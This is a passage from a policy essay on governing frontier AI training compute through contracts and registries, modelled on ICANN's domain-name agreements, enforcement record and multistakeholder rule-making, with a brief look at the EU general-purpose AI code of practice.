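# Governing frontier AI training compute through contracts and registries

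## What is training compute, and who holds it?

Artificial intelligence developers train a model by running a very large amount of text, images or other data through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes for one model. The most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, require so much of it that only a handful of companies can afford the chips, buildings and electricity.

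That scarcity has made compute a favourite subject of AI policy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the source of much of the argument, held that compute is easier to govern than any other input to an AI system. Governments have since acted on the idea with export controls and reporting laws. A less familiar option is for companies to accept reporting duties by private agreement, backed by a shared record of who holds what. The internet's domain name system works roughly this way. The companies that record and sell names with endings such as .com do so under contracts with ICANN, a private non-profit body, that require them to follow common policies. Whether a similar system could work for compute depends on what training compute is, which companies hold it, and what each of them knows about the others' use of it.

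### The units

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number computers use for fractions. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times as much as GPT-2.

FLOP/s is a rate, the number of floating-point operations that hardware performs each second. FLOP is to FLOP/s as kilometres are to kilometres per hour, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion in policy writing. Manufacturers quote a peak rate that no training run sustains, because chips spend some time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that a run achieves.

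Chips differ in speed, so a simple count is a poor measure of computing power. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate on 8-bit numbers by that of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. US export controls use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip usually performs about twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, so its TPP stays roughly the same at different precisions. Aggregate TPP is the sum over many chips. Both measures rely on chip specifications, and Epoch warns that real performance can differ.

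### From chip designer to developer

Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei design the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million H100s in the last quarter of 2025, about 65.5% of the five companies' total, compared with 976,000 for Google and 132,000 for Huawei. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share at over 90% in 2024, but they counted only data-centre graphics processors, which excludes the chips Google designs for itself, so the difference between the two figures is not evidence that Nvidia's share fell.

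Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to order, usually TSMC of Taiwan for the most advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues give a 2020 figure of about 90% for TSMC's share of contract manufacturing at the 10-nanometre generation and below, with Samsung making the rest. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes these machines.

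Most of the finished chips go to the hyperscalers, the technology companies with the largest data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* reports that Google alone held around a quarter of the compute sold since 2022, about three quarters of it in its own chips.

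Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *AI data centers* estimates that the largest in late November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, the developer called xAI until SpaceX bought it. Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, was second with 1.019 million. Chinese sites are much smaller so far. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

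At the last link in the chain, chip owners and users are often different companies. A compute provider owns or runs data centres and rents out their capacity, usually as a cloud service. Two of the leading frontier developers mainly rent their compute. The table lists estimates of use from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) alongside the providers named in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

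| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta, its parent |
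| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI itself |

These ranges are wide because almost no company publishes its computing capacity. Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time, reporting 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. For DeepMind and Meta, outsiders have to guess how the parent company divides its chips among the AI laboratory, other products and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

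The central estimates for the five add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world total above 15 million at about the same time, so others probably held most AI compute. A register of every AI chip would therefore consist largely of hardware that trains no frontier model. Rental arrangements could also change. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI division, while OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in owning more of the compute they use. If they did, any scheme that relies on cloud providers to monitor developers would become less effective.

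### Why compute looks governable

Sastry and colleagues based their case on four properties: compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

Frontier training is detectable because it takes thousands of chips, often tens of thousands, which need power, cooling and building permits. Epoch AI's work is fairly good evidence that detection works in practice. According to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch's researchers find sites from satellite images, permits and company announcements, and where they do not know the chips, they infer the power from the visible cooling equipment. They report that about 80% of their power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is respectable given that they have no right to enter the sites. The estimates can change within weeks. Epoch listed Colossus 2 at 946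 megawatts in its ranking of 6 November 2026 and at 1,246 megawatts in its database later that month. Sites under 100 megawatts are harder to find, and a developer might one day spread its training over many of them.

A satellite image also does not show what the chips are computing. Sastry and colleagues conceded that identifying the models inside a data centre would require its owner to monitor and report, which raises privacy problems.

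Excludability means that whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Data and algorithms lack this property, since anyone can copy them once they are public. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Excludability probably matters more than the other three properties for a regime that rests on contracts, because a private company can stop supplying anyone who breaks the rules but cannot fine or imprison them.

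Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips, and each chip has a published speed. Sastry and colleagues distinguished measuring hardware in this way from measuring a model's training compute, for which no fully standard method existed when they wrote.

Belfield compares the concentration of the AI supply chain with that of nuclear materials. Each sensitive good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. He concludes that international governance could focus on five to ten companies and proposes that access to the newest chips should depend on accepting oversight.

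Belfield envisions governments imposing that condition. But the four properties do not require it to come from a government, and Sastry and colleagues explicitly include decision-makers at AI companies and standard-setting bodies among the "policymakers" who might use them.

The argument's weak point, as Belfield acknowledges, is its assumption that better models will continue to need more compute in large concentrations. If returns to scale faltered, or if better algorithms or distributed training made big clusters unnecessary, control over chips would bring much less control over AI. Sastry and colleagues add that small specialised models can be dangerous even when they use too little compute to be detected by such a scheme, and that controls on compute can themselves concentrate power. That last concern is fairly serious for a private regime, in which the largest owners of chips might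 end up writing the rules for their own customers.

### Chips owned, capacity rented, runs performed

A duty to report compute could apply to the chips a company owns, the capacity it rents, or the training runs it performs. These differ at Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, where Amazon owns the hardware, some 818,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic uses it. The public knows next to nothing about the training runs themselves, including what Anthropic trains there, on how many chips and for how long.

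Knowledge of compute is divided in the same way. An owner has its purchase records, and a landlord and tenant both have the lease, but only the developer can be relied on to know the total FLOP used to train a model. A landlord with full records of its own machines would still struggle to work out that total, because a developer such as OpenAI rents from several providers and each has records of only part of its compute use.

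Not all rented capacity is used for training. According to Epoch AI, about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development and half to inference (running finished models for users). In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to research and experiments, and a smaller share went to final training runs.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a rule under which a data centre's chips need a US export licence if it provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing service to Chinese and certain other foreign companies. That is equivalent to about 758 H100 chips, based on the figures for an exemption in a US rule of January 2025, since rescinded. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that the exemption covered shipments of up to 26.9 million TPP a year to any one recipient.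 Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* gives the same exemption as some 1,700 H100s, which implies about 15,824 TPP per chip.

Dividing 15,824 by 16 bits gives a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, or roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Assume also that training achieves 40% utilisation and that the chips run for a whole year, about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, without a break:

758 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ s ≈ 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

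That is just under 10²⁵ FLOP. The thresholds at which existing laws attach duties to a model include 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. On the same assumptions, a cluster of 100,000 H100s performs 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each second, so it passes 10²⁵ in a little under three days and 10²⁶ in about a month.

The smaller result depends heavily on the assumptions. At 42% utilisation, the 758 chips would cross 10²⁵ within the year. Training on 8-bit numbers, which Epoch believes is now widespread at the major laboratories, doubles the peak rate and could nearly double the total. Only the people running the job know its utilisation and number precision.

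A report of computing capacity is a poor substitute for a report of its use, and vice versa. A list of chips puts a rough ceiling on what their holder could train in a given time. Colossus 2 could in principle pass 10²⁵ FLOP in under five hours if SpaceXAI used the whole site for one run, but the site's size alone doesn't show whether that has ever happened. Reports of training runs leave out the chips available for the next run.

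### Statute, contract and registry

A cloud provider might report its large customers because a statute or contract requires it to, or because it would lose something by staying off a register.

A statute and the regulations that agencies make under it bind everyone within their reach, whether they agree or not, and the state punishes those who disobey. The export rule on 12 million TPP is an example. A statute's reach depends on the power of the state behind it. The power of the United States extends some way beyond its borders, but that of most countries does not.

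A contract binds only those who sign it, but they can be in any country. The usual sanctions are suspension and termination. A contract can also pass on a duty through a flow-down clause, which obliges a party to impose the same terms on its own customers or suppliers. A chip maker could use such a clause to make a cloud provider require reports from developers. Much of the paperwork already exists. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute under long-term agreements, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and a reporting clause could be added to such an agreement at the next renewal. But the other party can refuse the clause unless the party asking for it is a gatekeeper, meaning that it controls something the other party cannot do without.

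A registry works by making a benefit depend on registration. Website owners voluntarily keep their names in a domain registry, the database for one internet ending such as .com, because browsers cannot find a site by name without an entry there. A compute registry, meaning an authoritative record of chips, data centres or training runs, has no such built-in benefit, because an H100 chip runs just as fast unregistered. A chip maker, cloud provider or government would have to make a benefit depend on registration, for instance by refusing new chips or repairs to owners who do not register.

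## How do contracts bind the companies that run internet domain names?

To find example.com, a computer first checks the root, the single list of all internet endings, for the servers that hold the records for .com. Those servers direct it to the servers for example.com. An ending missing from the root is useless to almost everyone, however well its operator runs it.

ICANN, which is based in California, coordinates the root, the list of domain endings such as .com. It has linked contracts with the companies that need a place on that list and those that want to sell names under the listed endings.

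### From the root to the website owner

ICANN signs a registry agreement with each domain registry and an accreditation agreement with each registrar, a retailer that sells names to the public. Each domain registry also has a contract with the registrars that sell its names. Each registrar has a contract with its customers, called registrants, most of whom never deal with ICANN.

ICANN's *Registry Agreement* (2026), the standard contract for new endings, leaves few ways to avoid this chain of contracts. With minor exceptions, a domain registry may sell names only through accredited registrars. It must offer them all the same contract, and ICANN must approve any material change. If the domain registry subcontracts any part of running the ending, a flow-down clause requires the subcontract to impose all of the domain registry's own duties. The accreditation agreement sets terms that registrars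 must include in their contracts with customers. A domain registry may register up to 500 names for itself without a registrar, but it must then accept those customer terms too.

The duty to act against abuse shows how the chain of contracts works. Since 5 April 2024, domain registries and registrars have had to act when someone uses a name for phishing, malware or a few similar purposes. Suppose a registrant sets up a fake bank site and a victim reports it to the registrar. *Notice of Breach of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026), by ICANN's head of compliance, Jamie Hedlund, says the registrar must investigate promptly and then take whatever action is reasonably necessary to stop or disrupt the abuse. That often means suspending the name, which takes the site down even though the fraudster has no contract with ICANN and may live where no court will help the victim.

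ICANN reads "promptly" quite strictly. In July 2026, the Estonian registrar Trustname confirmed that a customer's domain name was being used for phishing and to steal card details, and suspended it three days later. ICANN treated the delay as a breach of contract, as Murphy reported in *"Bulletproof" registrar takes a bullet to the head* (2026) on the trade news site Domain Incite.

Country endings, such as .de, are largely outside this system, and ICANN's compliance staff close complaints about them as out of scope.

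### Agreeing to rules that do not exist yet

ICANN's board approved the current registry agreement on 12 March 2026. ICANN's *New gTLD Program 2026 Round Implementation Status Update* (2026) lists several rounds of public comment on the draft, including one that ended on 27 January. The contract lasts ten years and then renews for another ten, unless ICANN is already terminating it or arbitrators or courts have found the domain registry in breach at least three times during the term.

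Under clause 2.2, the contract's most unusual provision, the domain registry promises to follow ICANN's consensus policies, including those ICANN has yet to adopt. A company that signs in 2026 therefore agrees to obey policies that ICANN might adopt in 2033, through a process in which the company can take part but cannot veto the outcome.

Few businesses would sign that without limits, and an annex called Specification 1 supplies them. A consensus policy may deal with:

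- issues that need a uniform solution to keep the internet or the domain name system interoperable, secure or stable
- technical and performance standards for a domain registry's services
- the security and stability of its database
- policies that domain registries need in order to carry out other consensus policies
- disputes about who may register a name, as opposed to how they use it
- common ownership of domain registries and registrars

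A consensus policy may not set prices for a domain registry's services, change the fees the registry pays ICANN, alter the terms for renewal or termination, weaken ICANN's duty to treat domain registries equally, or change these limits. In an emergency, two thirds of ICANN's board can impose a temporary policy, but it lapses within a year unless it becomes a consensus policy first.

Other changes require an amendment, which is how the abuse duty was added. Under clause 7.6, an amendment to all the agreements needs approval from a majority of domain registries, with one vote per ending, and from registries that together pay two thirds of the fees. If they refuse, the board can in some cases impose it by a two-thirds vote, but only for a "substantial and compelling reason in the public interest" and after further consultation. The board cannot use this power to raise its own fees or change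 Specification 1. A domain registry that objects to an amendment can avoid it by giving 180 days' notice to leave, but it then loses the ending.

### What a domain registry must hand over

Clause 2.3 requires data escrow, which means the domain registry must deposit copies of its database with an independent company that ICANN approves. The registry deposits a full copy every Sunday and may send just the changes on the other six days. The escrow company checks each deposit within 24 hours and tells ICANN whether it is complete. If the contract ends, the domain registry goes bankrupt or eight days pass without a valid full copy, ICANN can demand everything in escrow and receive it within a day.

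Under clause 2.4, the domain registry also has 20 days from the end of each month to send ICANN two reports, each a plain table of numbers.

The transactions report has 39 fields for every registrar that sells the ending. They cover the number of names it manages, its new registrations and renewals (split by length, from one year to ten), the names it gained from or lost to competitors, its transfer disputes, its deletions and restorations, and its attempted registrations, successful or not. The activity report has 38 fields on the domain registry's systems, such as the number of registrars connected to them, the lookups they received and answered, and the commands of each type they processed. ICANN agrees to make reasonable efforts to keep both reports confidential for three months.

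Neither report covers who the registrants are or what they do with their names. Nearly every field is a count that the registry's computers already produce when running the database, so reporting should cost the registry very little.

The fees a domain registry pays ICANN also depend on the number of registrations and renewals. At 2025 rates, a registry pays $6,437.50 per quarter for each domain ending. If an ending has more than 50,000 transactions in a year, the registry also pays $0.2575 for every year of registration sold. A registry that sold a million years of registration annually under one ending would owe $25,750 + $257,500 = $283,250 a year.

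This gives the domain registry a reason to understate its sales, but doing so would be fairly risky. ICANN also receives a daily list of every registered name, with its registrar, creation date and expiry date, and can compare this list with the monthly totals. If an audit relates to an underpayment of more than 5% in a quarter, the domain registry must pay for the audit.

Clause 2.11 lets ICANN audit a domain registry up to twice a year. ICANN can ask for documents and, with ten days' notice, visit the premises. If a registry fails two audits in a row, ICANN can audit it every quarter.

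### From breach to termination

When ICANN finds a material breach, it notifies the domain registry, which has 30 days to fix it. If the registry doesn't, ICANN can give at least 30 days' notice that it will terminate the contract. The registry can dispute this, first through mediation, in which a neutral lawyer tries to help the two sides settle, and then through arbitration, in which private judges issue a binding decision under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce. The arbitration hearing takes place in Los Angeles and normally lasts no more than a day.

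ICANN has to prove its case, and if the domain registry files for arbitration in time, ICANN can't terminate the contract until the arbitration is decided. Even if ICANN never delays, a domain registry that uses every deadline can put off the start of arbitration for 141 days: 30 to fix the breach, 30 to request mediation, 60 for the mediation and 21 to file. That is much longer than a phishing attack, which may be over in an afternoon.

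Financial penalties are a small part of the remedies. Clause 5.3 caps a domain registry's ordinary liability to ICANN at the fees it paid over the previous twelve months. For a domain ending that incurs only the fixed fee, the cap is $25,750, which is probably less than the legal fees for a dispute. Arbitrators can add punitive damages or temporarily stop a registry from selling new names, but only if it has broken the contract repeatedly and wilfully.

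The serious threat to a domain registry is termination of its contract. Under clause 7.12, the registry does not own its domain ending. When the contract ends, ICANN can appoint a successor, give it the data from escrow and point the root at its servers. If a company uses a domain ending only for itself, ICANN generally needs that company's consent to do this. Since a successor can keep the names working, ICANN can remove a failing operator without taking its customers offline. Without escrow, every termination would harm thousands of people who had done nothing wrong, and ICANN would presumably be far more reluctant to terminate a contract.

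Registrars get less time. Hedlund's *Notice of Termination of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026) gives the dates for Netestate, an American registrar. ICANN declared the breach on 11 February 2026 and gave Netestate until 4 March to fix it. On 1 April, ICANN sent notice that the agreement would end on 17 April, 65 days after the breach notice.

### The enforcement record

ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026) covers the first 20 months of the abuse rules, from 5 April 2024 to 5 December 2025. Staff opened 463 investigations under those rules and issued four formal breach notices. Across all its rules, ICANN took 3,919 enforcement actions in the same period and published 22 breach notices.

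The two numbers differ because ICANN's procedure has two stages. ICANN first writes to the company privately, sometimes three or more times, to ask for evidence or corrections. It issues a breach notice only if that fails, and publishes the notice with the company's name. The table sums the monthly figures from ICANN (2026) for July 2025 to June 2026.

| | Registrars | Domain registries |
|---|---|---|
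| Complaints received | 23,975 | 3,128 |
| Informal notices | 2,434 | 360 |
| Breach notices | 23 | 0 |
| Suspensions | 0 | Not applicable |
| Termination notices | 18 | 0 |

From October 2024 to October 2025, ICANN and the accounting firm KPMG audited the registries for 21 domain endings, examining more than 1,800 documents from 14 countries and territories. When ICANN published the results in January 2026, 12 endings had a clean report, which could mean that the operator had fixed its problems before the audit closed. The other nine each had at least one unresolved problem. According to CADE's *ICANN releases January 2026 audit report on gTLD registry compliance* (2026), most of these problems concerned reserved names or errors in the tables that govern names in non-Latin scripts. By late February, operators had fixed the problems with seven of the nine endings. None of the problems unresolved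 in January involved abuse, but on that subject the audit mainly tested whether operators understood the new rules and had procedures to follow them.

Eleven of the 18 termination notices to registrars went out in April 2026. Hedlund's *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026) gives unpaid fees as the main reason, along with a failure to provide information and documents. The pattern was similar in 2025, when nine of the 13 registrars that received a formal notice had not paid their fees and four had failed to escrow their data, according to ICANN's annual figures. (Some had done both.) Only two had failed to stop abuse, even though abuse accounted for 57% of the complaints ICANN received about registrars in the year to January 2026.

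That contrast is less damning than it looks, because most complaints fall outside the contracts (93.8% of those in April 2026, Hedlund reports). But it does show that the system most easily handles breaches with a yes-or-no test, such as whether a company has paid an invoice or deposited a file. Deciding whether a company acted "promptly" against a phishing site takes judgement, and the evidence may have vanished by the time anyone checks.

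In September 2026, ICANN terminated the registrar Trustname over abuse. Trustname advertised itself as "bulletproof" and claimed it would take down a name only after court orders from three jurisdictions. In one case, it gave a customer who was spreading malware three days' warning to move to another registrar.

ICANN had been pressing Trustname privately since at least February. CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate* counts four breach notices in 78 days, followed by a termination notice on 27 August that took effect on 11 September. Between January and August, the typical share of Trustname's domain names reported for phishing rose from about 0.7% to about 10%, while the company was supposedly making its repairs.

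ICANN also terminated a registrar called IPIP, effective 13 September. IPIP's failings were more usual. It had unpaid fees, missing escrow deposits and a broken lookup service for registration data, and several of its contacts could not be reached by telephone or email.

### Does ICANN ever punish a large company?

Murphy gives the sizes of 18 registrars that ICANN terminated between January and September 2026. Fifteen apparently had no domain names left. Brennercom had about 40, the Hong Kong firm 0101 Internet had about 1,200, and Trustname had fewer than 1,500 when he last counted. The 10% of Trustname's names with phishing reports would therefore have been fewer than 150.

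Larger operators do receive breach notices. ICANN sent its first notice under the abuse rules to a domain registry. After putting new systems in place, the registry found and dealt with more than 450,000 malicious names within a few months, so the domain ending it runs is not small. In January 2026, ICANN sent another notice to a company that had failed to investigate reports about nearly 20,000 names allegedly tied to investment and cryptocurrency fraud.

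So ICANN is willing to accuse a fairly large company, but every company whose contract it terminated in 2026, and whose size is known, was tiny or dormant. Large companies may fix problems while the procedure is still private, because they have compliance staff and a lot to lose. Or ICANN may hesitate to cut off a company with millions of customers. The published record doesn't show which explanation is right, because ICANN does not name the companies it deals with informally.

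### Are the remedies too weak?

Murphy's main criticism of ICANN is that it acts too slowly. The four Chinese companies among April's eleven registrars had been in trouble over unpaid fees for three or four years. The other seven, all under common ownership in the United States, had owed fees since at least September 2024, and Murphy found that ICANN took no action on their case throughout 2025. He notes that when a registrar stops paying a domain registry, the registry tends to cut it off much sooner.

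Renewing the contracts of companies that are breaking them is harder to excuse. In June 2025, ICANN renewed the accreditation of a Chinese registrar, Wanyuhulian, which was at least nine months behind on its fees and had not supplied the required details of its address, officers and owners. ICANN has probably done this more than once. Its termination notice to Netestate, one of the seven American registrars, gives the date of their agreement as 7 September 2025, about a year after Netestate stopped paying. If a company can renew its contract without paying or proving who owns it, the contract's other duties can't bind it very strongly.

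Another weakness is that ICANN uses almost no penalties between writing letters and ending the contract. It can suspend a registrar, but did not do so in the twelve months to June 2026. CircleID's *ICANN's New Data Sharpens the Picture of DNS-abuse Enforcement* (2026) concludes that raw totals of complaints and cases cannot show whether enforcement has become "more muscular or merely busier".

Leticia Castillo, who leads ICANN's work on abuse, responded to this criticism in February 2026 by calling the public notices "just the tip of the iceberg". She argued that most companies correct the problem during the private stage, and that getting them to do so is the purpose of enforcement. By December 2025, companies had completed 37 remediation plans under the abuse rules, each with deadlines and checks by ICANN staff, and ICANN's cases had led directly to action against more than 22,000 malicious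 names. One domain registry overhauled its procedures after a breach notice, and auditors who later examined them found nothing wrong. ICANN is also developing a programme to look for abuse itself instead of waiting for complaints.

This is a fair answer on abuse, because getting one large operator to change its systems does far more good than terminating a dozen empty companies. However, most of the evidence for it comes from ICANN, and outsiders can't check what happened in the private cases. It also doesn't answer the complaint about delay, since a registrar with no domain names and no working email address has nothing to fix.

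### Why companies comply at all

A contract with such modest penalties keeps binding the companies only because ICANN controls the root, the list of domain endings they need to be on. There has to be a single root. If two companies ran .shop with different records, the same address would lead to different websites depending on whose list a computer used. Everyone therefore gains from using the same list, and a domain registry that quarrelled with ICANN could join a rival root only by giving up nearly all its users. Governments, however, can block an ending within their borders, and the registry agreement frees ICANN from liability if they do.

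The companies also never stop depending on the root. A domain registry needs its entry in the root every time a computer looks up an address, so ICANN's threat to give the domain ending to someone else is as serious in the ninth year of the contract as in the first. If ICANN had sold domain endings outright, it would have lost this leverage after the sale.

Finally, the company has to be earning money from the names. The seven American registrars no longer were after September 2024, when they lost all their names, a little over 1,000 each, and apparently their right to sell .com. They stopped paying ICANN at about the same time, and its staff tried for the rest of the year to reach them, without success. ICANN eventually terminated their contracts, but by then they had no business left to lose.

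## How does bottom-up multistakeholder rule-making work, and does AI have anything like it?

Domain registries and registrars agree in their contracts to obey policies that ICANN adopts in the future, so it matters who writes them. ICANN uses multistakeholder governance, in which companies, technical experts, civil society and governments make the rules together. The process is bottom-up because volunteers draft each policy. Except in emergencies, ICANN's board can only accept or reject a draft.

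### How ICANN made a rule against stolen domain names

A thief who breaks into a domain owner's account can change the recorded owner and then move the domain to a registrar in another country, where the victim will struggle to get it back. In 2011, ICANN had rules for moving domains between registrars but no procedure for a change of owner.

On 29 August 2011, ICANN's staff published an issue report, which describes a problem and advises whether ICANN has the power to deal with it. On 22 September, the council of the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), which makes ICANN's policy for domain endings such as .com, voted to begin work. A working group open to any volunteer released a first draft for public comment in June 2012 and delivered its final report on 9 October. The council approved the report on 17 October, ICANN invited comments again, and the board adopted the policy on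 20 December 2012.

All of that took less than 16 months. But the rule did not take effect until 1 December 2016, almost four years later, because ICANN still had to turn the recommendations into detailed text and the companies had to change their systems. It then applied without any company having to sign anything new. Registrars had to get confirmation from both the old and the new owner before changing the record. They then had to block any move to another registrar for 60 days, unless the old owner had opted out beforehand.

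The 60-day lock also caught honest people who had just bought a name, and in 2025 another working group recommended abolishing it.

### Who has a vote

The GNSO council has 20 voting members in two houses. Domain registries and registrars hold six of the seven votes in one house. In the other, business users and non-commercial users hold six votes each out of thirteen. A nominating committee fills the remaining seat in each house. A policy needs a majority in both houses to pass, so at least four votes in the first and seven in the second. A single company therefore can't veto a policy, but the registries and registrars can block one if they all vote together.

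ICANN's board has 16 voting directors. The nominating committee picks eight, parts of its community elect seven, and the chief executive has the last seat. If two thirds of each house of the council back a policy, the board can reject it only by a vote of more than two thirds.

Governments have no vote in either body. They sit on the Governmental Advisory Committee, which has about 180 members and advises the board on public policy. The board needs 60% of its votes to reject the committee's advice and must then look for a solution that both sides can accept, but these requirements apply only if no member formally objected to the advice.

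The United States government had some leverage over ICANN through a contract for managing the root. When that contract expired on 1 October 2016, new bylaws gave a similar role to five groups acting together as the "Empowered Community". They are the GNSO, its counterparts for country endings and for internet addresses, a committee for individual users, and the governments' committee. Together they can reject ICANN's budget and strategic plans, veto changes to its bylaws, remove directors and take the board to independent review. Dismissing the whole board requires support from at least four of the five groups. The community cannot use these powers to rewrite a policy, and most are too drastic for everyday disagreements.

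### What the model does well

Registrars process transfers every day and know more than most legislators about which checks will stop a thief, though the unpopular lock suggests that they can still get it wrong. A policy also takes effect on the same day for companies in Estonia, China and the United States, without a treaty. Because the companies help to write the rules and hold almost half the council's power to block them, they have fewer grounds to complain when ICANN enforces the rules.

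Charles Mok, a Stanford University researcher and longtime ICANN participant, writes in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* that every domain name has to be unique, so somebody can charge for it. The fees give ICANN a steady income, which also pays for open participation. Mok attributes the system to unusually good luck. The US government wanted to hand over the administration, the engineers who built the internet had ideas about how to run it, and people wanted a single worldwide network. He doubts that any sane person wants a single worldwide AI.

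### Capture, attendance and delay

Leibovitch (2025), writing on the mailing list of ICANN's individual users, called the model "a smokescreen to enable an industry to regulate itself". He thinks the technical committees do good work but says nobody outside ICANN holds up its policy-making as an example to follow.

The council's voting rules partly support him. The contracted companies cannot pass a policy on their own, because they also need seven votes from the users' house. But either side can block a policy, which favours existing rules. That usually suits the companies, because the industry started with very few rules.

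Open working groups have a related problem. Anyone may join, but a year of conference calls in English is much easier for a registrar's policy staff than for an unpaid volunteer. Members speak for themselves or for whoever pays them. The billions of people who use domain names did not choose them, so a working group can reach a real consensus among its participants without having a mandate from anyone else.

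Bottom-up rule-making can also be slow. The rule on stolen names took 63 months from issue report to contractual effect. If the capacity of the largest AI data centre kept doubling every seven months, Epoch AI's estimate of the recent rate, it would grow about 500-fold over the same period, and a threshold written at the start would be useless by the end. ICANN can act faster in an emergency. On 17 May 2018, its board adopted temporary rules on the privacy of domain owners' details, eight days before the EU's data protection law began to apply. The full permanent policy took effect on 21 August 2025.

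Some policies are adopted but never enforced. In February 2014, ICANN's board adopted one that would have required the company that runs .com to hold the contact details of every .com domain owner, as most other domain registries did for their own domains. ICANN repeatedly postponed enforcement, partly because of European privacy law, and the company never had to make the change.

### Can anyone overrule the board?

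A person or company harmed by an ICANN decision can ask for an Independent Review Process, in which outside arbitrators decide whether ICANN broke its bylaws. Sophia Bekele, whose company DotConnectAfrica applied to run .africa, argues in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* that a claimant can spend millions of dollars, win, and get nothing.

Her main example is her own case. In 2013, the governments' committee advised against her application and the board accepted the advice. The arbitrators found in July 2015 that the board had broken its bylaws. ICANN then resumed its evaluation, rejected the application for lack of support from African governments, and gave .africa to a rival backed by the African Union. DotConnectAfrica sued in California and lost, because it had told the arbitrators that it could not go to court and the judge held it to that statement. Bekele also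 cites Dot Registry, which won its review and $235,000 in fees but was still refused .inc, .llc and .llp. Her other example is the registrar Namecheap, which won on transparency but did not get the contracts it had challenged changed.

Bekele addressed her article to Mok, who replied in the comments in March 2026. He said she had misread him and that he did not consider ICANN a model for AI. He accepted that her examples were "no doubt true", but said civil society had at least been part of ICANN from the beginning, which it has not been in AI governance. Bekele answered by quoting a 2024 post in which he called ICANN "another potential model".

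So Mok's reply corrects Bekele's account of his views but leaves her criticism of the review process largely unanswered. A better answer would be that the arbitrators in the .africa and Dot Registry cases worked under rules that ICANN replaced in October 2016, and that arbitrators' decisions now bind ICANN. Winning a review can also make a difference. Amazon won one in 2017, and in 2019 the board let it have .amazon despite years of opposition from Brazil and Peru. Bekele is also a party to the dispute, and no court has tried her allegations of staff misconduct.

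Namecheap's case came after the reforms, though, and shows that the main weakness remains. The arbitrators can declare that ICANN broke its bylaws, but they generally leave the board to decide the matter again. A frontier developer would probably want a stronger remedy before giving a private body commercially sensitive records of its compute.

### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the closest thing in AI to ICANN's open drafting. It explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, most of them academics, to lead four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. The experts published three drafts for comment before releasing the final code on 10 July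 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline.

That is a little over nine months, far less time than ICANN takes. But the 13 experts wrote the text, participants could only comment on it, and there was no council in which any group could block it. Developers also had separate workshops with the experts, which some civil society groups resented.

Any provider of a general-purpose model may sign the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Refusing avoids much less than it would under a purely private code, since Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does. The drafting was multistakeholder, but the binding force comes from the statute, under which the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

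### Private regulators with a state licence

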